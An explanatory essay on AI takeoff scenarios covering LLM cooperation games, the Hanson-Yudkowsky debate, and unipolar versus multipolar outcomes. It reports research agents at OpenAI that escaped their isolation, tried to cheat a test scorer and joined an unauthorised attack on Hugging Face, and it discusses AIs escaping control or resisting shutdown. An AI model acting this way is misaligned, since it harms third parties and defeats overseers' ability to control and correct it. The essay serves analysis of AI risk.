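Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested language models on a game that reproduces Olson's problem with two players. In each of 20 rounds, a player receives 10 points and decides how many to put in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who contributes C points when the two contributions total T earns

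(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a player that cares only about its own score should contribute nothing. Yet each player earns 16 points if both contribute everything, compared with 10 if both contribute nothing.

The researchers told a model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself. In their first two studies, the claim that the model was playing itself was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. The results therefore show how a model acts when it is told that it is playing a copy of itself.

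When both players were told to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed less if they thought they were playing themselves, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points on average. When both were told to maximise their own points, all four contributed more, by between 2.0 and 3.3 points. (One sentence in the paper says the selfish pairs also contributed less, but its results table shows an increase.) The researchers then reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name in every round. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, in no consistent direction. Believing that it faces a copy does not seem to stably affect how much a model cooperates, at least for models of that generation.

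*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested real copies by pairing each of five commercial models with itself in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do. Each player had a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. Over 10,000 pairs, cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs, so identical weights did not determine how the copies treated each other.

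Some evidence suggests that similarity helps models cooperate. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared pairs of models across four games and found that they cooperated more when their internal representations were more similar. But similar models have often had similar training, which might explain both the resemblance and the cooperation.

These games are a poor test of the perfect cooperation Sotala describes, because each player has its own score, and two copies that each want more points for themselves have different goals. The experiments are still evidence against the simpler idea that copies will cooperate just because they are copies.

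### Thousands of agents at once

Companies already run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, in very large numbers. Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic said it screened every action before the agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all.

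The figure of 30,000 is the size of the workforce and doesn't show how much information the agents share. They clearly pass the test of common control, as long as the screening works. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that Anthropic also reviews activity afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which suggests that checking each agent separately is not enough.

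An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives much better evidence about coordination. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, meaning to keep them isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had authorised the communication or the attack.

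About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents did not need identical weights to join in. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and shared the aim of finding a general way to cheat the test's automatic scorer. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

Some of the cooperation resembled that of the minds without self-interest that Sotala describes. Agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to obtain information for what they called the "collective". But the agents recruited for these experiments often had little of their budget left, or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose. One agent promised to take part in an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and went ahead only under pressure from another agent.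 The agent that first proposed a different experiment cancelled its attempt because it judged the risk to its task too high.

The agents also did not act as a single mind. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, a large share for one agent among hundreds but far from complete control. Agents undid each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using digital signatures to prove who had written their messages.

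Sotala's bandwidth ratio supports the same judgement. The 1,200 agents exchanged seventy thousand messages and files, or about 58 per agent. Many messages were a single line, though some files were large. The record of one agent's work often ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the agents did far more thinking privately than they shared.

It is uncertain why the agents cooperated. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, which might explain the cooperation without any special bond between copies. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

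### Growth depends on information, power on control

Whether a takeoff is individual or collective depends mostly on how the copies share information. If one of a million copies finds a better way to design AI and all the others have it within the hour, the population improves almost like a single system, and "individual takeoff" is a fair description. If copies of the same model work for rival firms and sell their discoveries to one another, growth looks much more like Hall's trading community. The copies have identical weights in both cases. This matters indirectly, because copies can usually use each other's discoveries more easily than different models can.

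Copies of an AI count as one power if the same party controls them all. A government with a million obedient AIs is one power, even if those AIs never communicate. If two hostile governments use the same model, they are two powers, even if their AIs exchange scientific results every day. Shared goals can take the place of control, since agents that want exactly the same outcome have no reason to fight over it. This lasts only as long as the goals stay the same, and copies that learn from different experiences or modify themselves could develop different goals.

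A developer can also lose control of its agents while everything else stays the same. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents did things that OpenAI had not permitted. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them. If the agents had been able to prevent such a shutdown, it would no longer have made sense to count them as part of OpenAI's power. Whether they then counted as one new power or several hundred would have depended on whether any of them could make the others obey.

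## Local and global growth in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

The debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky also centred on how much AIs would share with one another. They argued in blog posts in November and December 2008 and again in a ninety-minute live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of the live debate and a summary by Sotala.

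Growth is local if it happens mostly inside one project, which makes its own improvements and keeps them, and global if improvements come from all over the economy and spread through trade and imitation. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments had ever mattered as much. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky above 10 per cent.

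Global growth can also be fast. Hanson expected an economy with machine workers to double every week to every month, compared with about every sixteen years at the time. If an AI sector started at 1 per cent of the size of the rest of the economy and doubled every month while the rest stood still, it would catch up in less than seven months and be a hundred times as large in just over thirteen. No legislature could keep up with that, so Hanson's scenario could also be a hard takeoff.

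### Yudkowsky's case for local growth

Yudkowsky starts from the intelligence explosion, which continues only if each improvement leads to enough others. He compares it to a pile of uranium, where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Suppose an AI's first improvement adds 10 points to its ability, and each later round adds k times as much as the one before. If k is 0.5, the later rounds add 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total never reaches 20. If k is 1.1, every round adds more than the last. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, has a very low k. It can speed itself up once, but being faster does not help it find anything else to improve. Yudkowsky thought few systems would fall in the narrow range between fizzling out and exploding, so people were unlikely to see an AI improve itself gradually.

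The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning that a small change can make growth uncontrollable. The example also shows how much the delay in each round affects the speed of growth, as the factory step did in the speed explosion.

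Yudkowsky's next premise is that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, which a few deep insights determine. In the 2011 debate he guessed that about ten more insights would take AI from below human level to far above it, perhaps only one or two of them very important. His evidence came from evolution. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same areas, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. The human advance did not require a brain a hundred times as large, so he saw no sign that improvements were becoming harder to find as brains approached our level. Hanson agreed that something important had changed, but thought it was the ability to save knowledge that used to be lost when its owner died. One such change does not show that a series of others remains to be made.

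Finally, the AI must manage without much outside help. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need so little data and computing power that a few programmers and the internet could supply what it needed. He also thought other AI projects would have little to offer, because their discoveries would be hard to transfer.

Yudkowsky's argument about timing is less convincing. A processor running at 2 gigahertz performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. The number of steps a takeoff requires could fall anywhere in a range much wider than these four powers of ten, so he concluded that a takeoff would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. But this treats each power of ten as about equally likely, and it counts only computation, while AI research also involves waiting for chips and experiments.

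Yudkowsky said that even a takeoff lasting two years would be fast enough for his main argument. Hanson replied that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. A slower local takeoff therefore depends on secrecy as well as on k.

### Hanson's case for global growth

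Hanson thought minds owe most of their power to content, meaning their many small, separable parts, such as facts, skills and routines. He compared a mind to a city. New York's roads and subways may be in the wrong places, but few people would leave it for an empty city with a better layout. Economists who study innovation find that most progress consists of small gains, and a large community will usually make more of these than one project.

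Even a series of deep insights might not give an AI enough power to take over the world. Twenty insights that each doubled its power would multiply that power by about a million, but Hanson reckoned that a takeover would require roughly the power of ten billion people. An AI that began as the equal of one person would need about 33 doublings to reach that level, and one that began below human level would need more.

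Yudkowsky thought this way of counting greatly overstated the power of a large population. He said that doubling the number of scientists doubles the number of papers but not the amount of science. He also thought that an AI could do the thinking involved in science at least a thousand times as fast merely by avoiding obvious human failings, such as clinging to silly ideas. Hanson replied that a person can see a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy but had no idea how to make a car.

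Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Some affect how long a project can keep the benefit of an improvement to itself. Leaked information and shared standards let others copy the leader, and firms that buy from one another share in each other's success. A leader gets further ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky accepted the list and suggested several additions. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output helps it make further improvements.

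Hanson also looked at the three times in the past few million years when growth sped up greatly and stayed faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans descend from at most a few thousand individuals who lived after the brain had changed. Farming spread more evenly. In parts of Europe and Africa and in Bali, invading farmers contributed only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population, because local people learned to farm too. Industry spread more evenly still by this measure. Western Europeans made up about 18 per cent of the world's population in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of people today descend from them, which would be less than a threefold gain in share.

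Hanson concluded that people had become better at sharing innovations, and that the next jump would probably spread widely too. But the trend rests on only three cases, and the number of descendants is a poor measure of power. He conceded that Western Europe gained much more in wealth, and that a country leading in AI might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about method. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had already tested on many cases, because it is easy to invent a theory that fits a few distant events. Yudkowsky objected that economists had tested those ideas only on people with ordinary human brains. Their models leave out how a worker's mind works, and he wanted to know what would happen when someone redesigned that mind.

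### Engelbart's tools

As a test that did not involve AI, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that builds tools, uses them to build better tools, and keeps nearly all of them to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Most investors would doubt such a plan, and he asked why a small team of AIs should be any more likely to succeed.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including about how to design better computer tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team had a long head start with the most powerful invention of the century. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming unusually productive, even at improving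 its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve most of the work of writing or inventing, which happens in parts of the brain that software cannot reach. If Engelbart overestimated the share of a writer's effort spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an improvement that he expected to be 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent.

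The team also relied on others for most of its progress. If a company creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent better at creating it speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 per cent. Even if a 50 per cent improvement led to a further 10 per cent and then another 1 per cent, the team would be about 67 per cent more productive, which would not be enough in a world with perhaps a thousand times as many people working on the same problems.

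Both explanations fit Engelbart's failure, so it cannot show which is right. It is also weak evidence about AI, because an AI might take over the thinking, which his tools could not do. But Yudkowsky's point about outside progress applies equally to AI companies, which buy their chips and electricity from others.

Yudkowsky thought that molecular nanotechnology might remove this dependence. If machines could build things atom by atom, a project could make computers and solar cells without suppliers. He suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI might start with proteins ordered by mail. Hanson saw no general tendency for production to become more local, since large central plants are often cheaper. He thought the mail-order example showed how extreme an intelligence Yudkowsky was assuming. Without such technology, local growth is much more plausible for software than for everything an AI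 needs.

### Whether AIs can trade what they learn

In 2008, AI researchers worked with many incompatible designs. Yudkowsky thought this would keep each AI's progress local. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time, and each formed its own concept of it and built further ideas on that concept, they would then think in different languages, even if both ran the same program. He expected that it would be easier for most AIs to relearn everything from the original data than to import another AI's knowledge. He thought improvements to an AI's program would be just as hard to sell to an AI with a different design.

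Hanson expected AI designs to become more alike. Early cars differed greatly, and some ran on steam, but manufacturers settled on similar designs once they could see what worked. Suppliers and repair shops then grew up around the common design. AI companies would have the same reason to adopt common standards, since a company that kept its own standards could not use what others discovered.

Growth could be local even if trade were easy, because a company might refuse to sell its discoveries, as UberTool does. Yudkowsky argued that incompatible designs would keep improvements local even if their owners wanted to trade them, so he did not have to assume that companies would keep secrets.

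### How the two sets of terms fit together

Local and global growth differ in where improvements come from and who gets them. Sotala distinguishes individual from collective takeoffs by whether one AI or a community outgrows humanity. Either kind of growth could lead to either kind of takeoff.

| | One system | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Local growth | An AI in a basement redesigns itself with little outside help | One company runs a million specialised copies that share results with one another but not with outsiders |
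| Global growth | The whole world uses one AI, and thousands of firms contribute improvements to it | Firms everywhere run different AIs and buy, sell and copy improvements |

Yudkowsky mainly feared the top left, an individual takeoff. Hanson expected the bottom right, which becomes a collective takeoff if the AIs outgrow humanity.

The company in the top right shows why the two distinctions differ. Its growth is local because outsiders neither supply the improvements nor receive them, but its takeoff is collective if no copy could outgrow humanity without the others. If the copies shared so much that they effectively became one AI, the case would move to the top left. Otherwise, the company has the kind of community Hall describes and keeps all the benefits to itself.

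The AI in the bottom left doesn't fit either of Sotala's terms well. It is a single system, but it could not have grown so powerful without the work of thousands of firms. Evidence that AIs benefit from sharing therefore supports a collective takeoff, but only evidence that they share with outsiders supports global growth.

### Global growth can still leave humans behind

A collective takeoff through worldwide trade works much as Hanson predicted. No AI gets far ahead of the others, and each gains from what the rest discover. In 2017, Sotala wrote about such a takeoff and named Hanson and Hall as having already made arguments like Vinding's. But Hanson's main argument is about the gap between one AI project and the next. Yudkowsky pointed out that this argument doesn't rule out AIs as a group getting far ahead of humans.

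Improvements that AIs trade would be of little use to a human brain, which wasn't designed to be upgraded. Yudkowsky compared humans in such an economy to a country that cannot adopt new technology or receive investment. People can in theory gain from trading with others who are better at everything, but employers have to train workers and check what they do, which can cost more than the work is worth. Yudkowsky doubted that a very fast AI would spend what felt like a year explaining something to a human who would probably still get it wrong.

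Yudkowsky also thought that the AIs might agree to get rid of humans and take their property. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger these institutions by robbing or killing humans. Yudkowsky thought human institutions work partly because people have a sense of honour, which AIs might lack. Hanson answered that large societies depend on institutions more than on honour, so selfish AIs would need them just as much.

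Hanson is probably right that AIs would need rules among themselves, but those rules would not have to protect humans. European states enforced property rights at home while seizing land in their colonies. Humans would be safer if AIs could not easily leave them out of the rules, for instance because humans and AIs jointly owned many companies.

### How the predictions have fared

The 2023 LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with how AI developed. It argues that Hanson did slightly better overall, though several commenters disagree.

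Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand. He thought Cyc could store sentences about the world without understanding them, while Hanson admired it and thought serious AI projects would want to import its knowledge. Today's leading models do not depend on Cyc, and by 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might contain the wrong knowledge or store it in the wrong format. Hanson also thought uploads would probably come before hand-built AI, and they still seem far away.

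Yudkowsky also argued that an AI with human-like ability in a job such as biology research could learn many other jobs. This claim has held up well, since the models best at programming can also do mathematics and translate. In 2023 the post called it too early to judge, because AIs could not yet make long-range plans. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 have since carried out plans lasting many hours.

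Hanson did much better than Yudkowsky on computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's rough estimate that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson wrote after the 2011 debate that AI usually succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods on a larger scale. A year later, the image-recognition program AlexNet succeeded this way by running neural networks on graphics chips, and until 2020 the computing power used in machine learning doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky has since said that AI needs so much computing power because human researchers are too limited to have found better methods. That may be true, but a small team in a basement is still unlikely to be first if building powerful AI takes huge data centres.

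Some commenters thought the post gave algorithms too little credit. One suggested that researchers in 2008 would have made more progress with today's papers than with today's chips. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, is a fairly simple idea that mattered a great deal. But Yudkowsky's argument depended on the important insights being few and also staying in one place, whereas Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and companies all over the world now use it.

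The record on trading knowledge is more mixed. Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike, and an improvement to the transformer can now help with speech and images as well as text. Researchers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, but this works best if the models began with the same weights and had similar early training, a condition that one commenter called a huge obstacle. Another commenter observed that developers mostly train new models from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

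Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky seems to have expected AIs to share so much through ordinary writing. Developers can train a small model on text from a larger one, and the agents in the July attack cooperated through written messages even though they were not all the same model. Yudkowsky was partly right, because reading another AI's conclusions does not transfer the skill that produced them. But AIs with different designs can still learn from one another this way, and Hanson's argument depends on that. The main barrier to sharing now is that companies want to keep their best work secret.

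The evidence on human content also points both ways. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view that a good architecture could do without centuries of human learning. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that a narrow system might manage without much content. Large language models are far more general, and their developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Developers came much closer to this than he expected, but most of their data was the human content he considered essential.

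Yudkowsky said in advance that it would count against him to some degree if researchers with only a partial understanding of intelligence pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability, perhaps with huge amounts of hardware, before it could improve itself. He thought this possible but unlikely, and it is a fair description of how language models developed. He ruled out researchers continuing to push such an AI well past the level of a very smart human without ever setting off an intelligence explosion, and that prediction is still open.

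Other claims are hard to judge because neither man was precise enough. Yudkowsky later said he had argued, against Hanson, that fairly simple designs would handle many subjects, but the post found no clear statement of this in the volume. One commenter compared such claims to astrology, in which a skilled writer can make almost any outcome look like a successful prediction.

Most of these tests are about how people would build AI, but a takeoff depends on what happens once AI does much of the building. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its models were leading about a quarter of the work on their successors. Many agents do this work, and the company keeps much of its research private but buys its chips from others. If a takeoff began there, it might at first look most like the company in the table, where growth is local but shared among many systems.

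## Unipolar and multipolar outcomes

If one company's AIs outgrew the rest of the economy, the company might end up ruling the world, or its government might seize the AIs and rule instead. Either outcome would be unipolar if it lasted, because one decision-maker would control the world. Rivals might also catch up, which would lead to a multipolar outcome with a dozen powers, none able to control the rest.

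The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations, where scholars count the world's centres of power and call a world with two of them bipolar. Writers on AI mostly drop this middle category. According to *Superintelligence 17*, another instalment of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, his multipolar scenario is any situation in which no single agent takes over the world, so it covers a world with two powers as well as one with many.

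### What a singleton must be able to do

Bostrom's term for the unipolar case, "singleton", predates his book. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

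The standard for a singleton is high. The United States never met it, even after the Cold War, when many scholars called the world unipolar because the United States was so much stronger than any other country. It could not have made Russia give up its nuclear weapons or set the tax rate in France.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic rather than a dictatorship, and it could contain people and organisations with many different goals, as a liberal state does. It could also be a superintelligent machine that guarantees everyone's security and otherwise does so little that people hardly notice it. A world full of elections and competing companies might therefore be unipolar. The test would be what happened when someone seriously tried to overturn the arrangement.

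Bostrom uses "agency" even more broadly. He would count as a singleton a world in which all advanced cultures shared the same basic values, or one in which everybody followed a moral code that favoured its followers, giving holdouts a selfish reason to join. Nobody would be giving orders in either world. But agreement alone does not seem to be enough, because a singleton must be able to stop threats to itself. If a single dissenter could build a weapon and break the consensus, the world would be peaceful but not a singleton.

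### Projects, holders of AI, and final powers

People use "multipolar" both for an AI race with many competitors and for a world that stays divided afterwards. It is clearer to count separately the projects trying to build powerful AI, the actors that have it during the takeoff, and the powers that remain afterwards. These numbers can differ greatly, as four hypothetical cases show.

| | Competing projects | Actors with powerful AI during the takeoff | Powers afterwards |
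|---|---|---|---|
| One company finishes three weeks early and wrecks its rivals' data centres | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Five companies finish together, and frightened governments put all five under one world authority | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Five companies finish together and none can overpower the others | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| A laboratory with no rivals gives copies of its AI to forty governments, which use them to guard against one another | 1 | 1, then 40 | 40 |

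A race with many entrants can end with one power, and many powers can emerge even if there is only one AI at first. A forecast that "AI will be multipolar" is therefore unclear unless the forecaster says whether it refers to the number of entrants at the start or the number of powers at the end.

Writers also disagree about what to count. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences. They define the polarity problem as working out how likely a unipolar outcome is if at least one AGI exists that plans strategically and seeks power. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts nations. If two hostile nations relied on AIs that secretly worked together, the post would count two powers and the philosophers perhaps only one. The better count depends on whether the nations could still overrule their AIs.

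### Hard cases

The United Nations is not a singleton, because its members have their own armies and can defy it. A world government would be a singleton if it had the only army and could enforce its laws everywhere, even if voters chose its leaders and each province ran its own schools. If several provinces kept nuclear weapons and could leave whenever they liked, the world would still be multipolar. Bostrom adds that a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

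A treaty among AIs is harder to classify. Suppose ten AIs, each with its own factories and weapons, agree to live in peace. If any of them can withdraw and rearm, the world is still multipolar, even if they all keep the treaty. They might instead, like the AIs that made a deal over farms and forests, hand enforcement to an eleventh system that none of them can override. If this enforcer could overrule them on anything, the world would be unipolar, even if it rarely stepped in. If it could only shoot down missiles, the ten would still decide among themselves how to use land and resources, so the world would be multipolar.

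The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that several AIs might negotiate a shared utility function, a rule that scores how good each possible outcome is. If none of them could later abandon it, they would become a single power without fighting each other.

A world with two superpowers that deter each other is multipolar. They might stay at peace for centuries out of fear, but neither can tell the other what to do. A commenter on Sotala's 2016 post thought having two AIs could be very different from having one, just as the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union would not have happened with a single superpower.

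If everyone used one company's model, the outcome could be unipolar or multipolar, depending on who controlled the copies. If the company could switch off or redirect every copy and no government could stop it, the company might well have enough control to make the world unipolar. If governments could send police to take over its data centres, they would hold the power. If users had downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines, power would be spread among them. If training had given the model a hidden aim that every copy would eventually act on together, the outcome could be unipolar, with the model in charge.

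### What would lead to few AIs or many

In Sotala's model, only one or a few AIs exist, at least for a while, if the key breakthrough is very hard to find, if AI needs more hardware than most organisations can afford, or if regulation effectively limits development to authorised groups. Many AIs exist if the takeoff is long and projects compete without effective regulation.

A breakthrough gives a project a lead only until rivals discover it themselves or steal it. If that takes six months, no rival has the breakthrough during a three-month takeoff, but rivals have it for most of a four-year takeoff. Sotala wondered how often a secret insight had put one company far ahead in a field that many others were working in. In at least one case, the transformer, Google published the insight instead of keeping it secret.

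The effect of expensive hardware depends on how openly researchers share their methods. Sotala, following Bostrom, argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, hardware becomes the main limit. Cheap hardware would then allow many AIs, while expensive hardware would let a few rich organisations monopolise the field for a time. That would still leave more than one organisation with AI, and their monopoly would weaken as prices fell. If training an AI costs 10 billion dollars and the price of computing halves every two years, the same training costs about 310 million dollars ten years later, which a government or a large company could easily pay.

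Dependence on hardware also makes regulation easier. Sotala cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who observed that the world's chips come from a few large factories, which regulators could find and control. One country's rules for its own laboratories would not limit the number of AIs elsewhere, but controlling the chip supply might.

Sotala thought competition was already too fierce in 2016 for a lone project to stay ahead for long. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) also considers a multipolar outcome more likely, because the gaps between competitors are narrow and physical limits slow the growth of hardware. He also expects an AI's power to grow more slowly than its intelligence. If power grew with the square root of intelligence, for instance, an AI four times as intelligent as its rival would be only twice as powerful.

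Others expect unipolar outcomes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post in favour of decentralised AI, concedes that most plausible scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years are unipolar. In the hopeful scenarios, a government takes over the laboratories or works closely with them. In the others, a single AGI escapes human control.

Even if we could reliably forecast the number of projects, we would not know how many powers there would be afterwards. Sotala points out that one organisation might deploy several AIs for different purposes without trying to make them cooperate, because it assumed their work would never overlap. If the AIs came into conflict and nobody could control them, a single project would have produced several powers.

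### How a divided world might later unite

A world that is multipolar after the takeoff may not stay that way. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

One of his reasons is that people have organised themselves into larger and larger groups, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now regional alliances and global institutions. If this trend continues, it leads to a single organisation for the whole world. New technology, such as better surveillance and reliable lie detectors, could make it easier to govern everyone. A power might also get far ahead in some later technology and use its lead to keep the others from catching up.

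People might also choose a singleton because some problems are too hard for independent powers to solve. Support could grow slowly, or a catastrophe could create it quickly. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

*Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading guide, describes another route, in which uploads come before other kinds of AGI. There might be many powerful uploads at first and then a second transition, to AGI. The group that led in uploads might extend its lead and develop AGI with little interference. In the multipolar scenario of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), outside constraints such as treaties stop AIs from improving before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, but a shift in power or an act of terrorism could still produce a singleton.

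These routes matter so much because a singleton might never end. Once it had good enough surveillance and security, nobody inside it could organise a challenge. If a divided world had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent singleton, the cumulative chance would be 63 per cent after one century and 95 per cent after three.

But the yearly chance may not stay at 1 per cent. If defence became much easier than attack, it could fall towards zero, and the world might stay divided permanently. Bostrom mentions that cryptography could make some centralised singletons harder to form, and that people might resist one if they thought it too dangerous. The historical trend he cites is also weaker than it looks. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. International institutions multiplied over the same period, but there are also more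 governments that can refuse to obey them.

Anyone who wants power to stay divided may have to act early. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that are feasible only with advance work. This seems right, because a country that has already pulled ahead has much less reason to sign such an agreement.

### Ten AIs with a 10 per cent chance each

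Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population survives, about a tenth of its members will be aligned and can speak up for humans. Even if most of the AIs were indifferent to humans, humans might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

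For a population of ten, the chance that at least one AI is aligned is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

This is much better than 10 per cent, but it assumes that whether each of the ten AIs is aligned is independent of the others. If a flaw in a shared training method determined whether they were aligned, either all of them would be or none would, and the chance would still be 10 per cent.

It also assumes that one aligned AI is enough to protect humans from as many as nine others, but that AI might need allies.

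| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Chance if the AIs are independent | Chance if alignment is perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and humans need three aligned AIs out of ten, they are slightly better off relying on a single AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity needs a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, and the comparison depends almost entirely on how large that is. In a population of a thousand independent AIs, the aligned share would almost always be close to 10 per cent, so humans would be quite safe if they needed 5 per cent and almost certainly lost if they needed 20.

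The real situation probably lies between independence and perfect correlation. Developers train their models on much of the same text, read the same research and hire one another's staff, and many AIs may be copies of a single model. If there were an even chance that one shared cause decided alignment for all ten, and the AIs were otherwise independent, the chance of at least one aligned AI would be about 38 per cent. More varied designs would make the AIs more independent but, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge, might also make it harder to align them all by the same method.

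*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) goes much further and concludes that competition among several AIs is better for humanity than dominance by one in every possible final scenario. This can't be right if the dominant AI would have been aligned, since adding rivals with other goals could only put humans at risk. A commenter on Sotala's post similarly argued that the extra AIs might have worse values than the first. The commenter also thought that people favour checks and balances because power corrupts humans, a weakness AIs need not have. Another replied that an AI with absolute power would still be dangerous, since its designers would get only one attempt.

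### What competition could do to humans

Competition could lower each AI's chance of alignment below 10 per cent. Hibbard expected that companies or nations barely able to build a superintelligence might cut corners on its ethics to have one at all. If competition reduced each AI's chance to 1 per cent, ten independent AIs would have about a 10 per cent chance of including an aligned one, which is no better than a single AI with a 10 per cent chance. A project without rivals might also use its extra time to make alignment more likely. A lone AI with a 70 per cent chance of alignment would be safer than ten hurried ones with 10 per cent each.

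Competitive pressure continues once the AIs are running. In Sotala's model, developers who are willing to sacrifice time and performance for alignment may see their AIs lose out to those of developers who are not. Aligned AIs' share of power could then shrink year after year, even if it began at 10 per cent or more.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity might also be a "civilian casualty" of a war between AIs. Suppose the ten AIs give humans a 65 per cent chance of a good start, and each later year brings a 2 per cent chance of a war that humans do not survive. After 93 years, humans' overall chance of a good outcome would be below 10 per cent. A one-time gamble on a single AI would then have been better, if an aligned singleton could prevent all such wars. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein grant that enough persistent conflict would reverse their conclusion, but they doubt that such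 conflict is likely.

AIs could do harm without fighting. Sotala mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged within minutes. Those programs were very simple, and it would be much harder to predict how AIs that reason in unfamiliar ways would respond to one another.

Bostrom's book describes a multipolar world that could be bad for many people even in peacetime. As *Superintelligence 17* summarises it, cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly in an economy with little regulation and strong property rights. As in Restrepo's model, wages fall to about the cost of the machines that could do the work, which may be less than a person needs to live on. All income goes to the owners of capital, including the owners of the AIs. Total income is so large that anyone with a reasonable number of shares becomes very rich, while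 everyone else relies on charity or redistribution.

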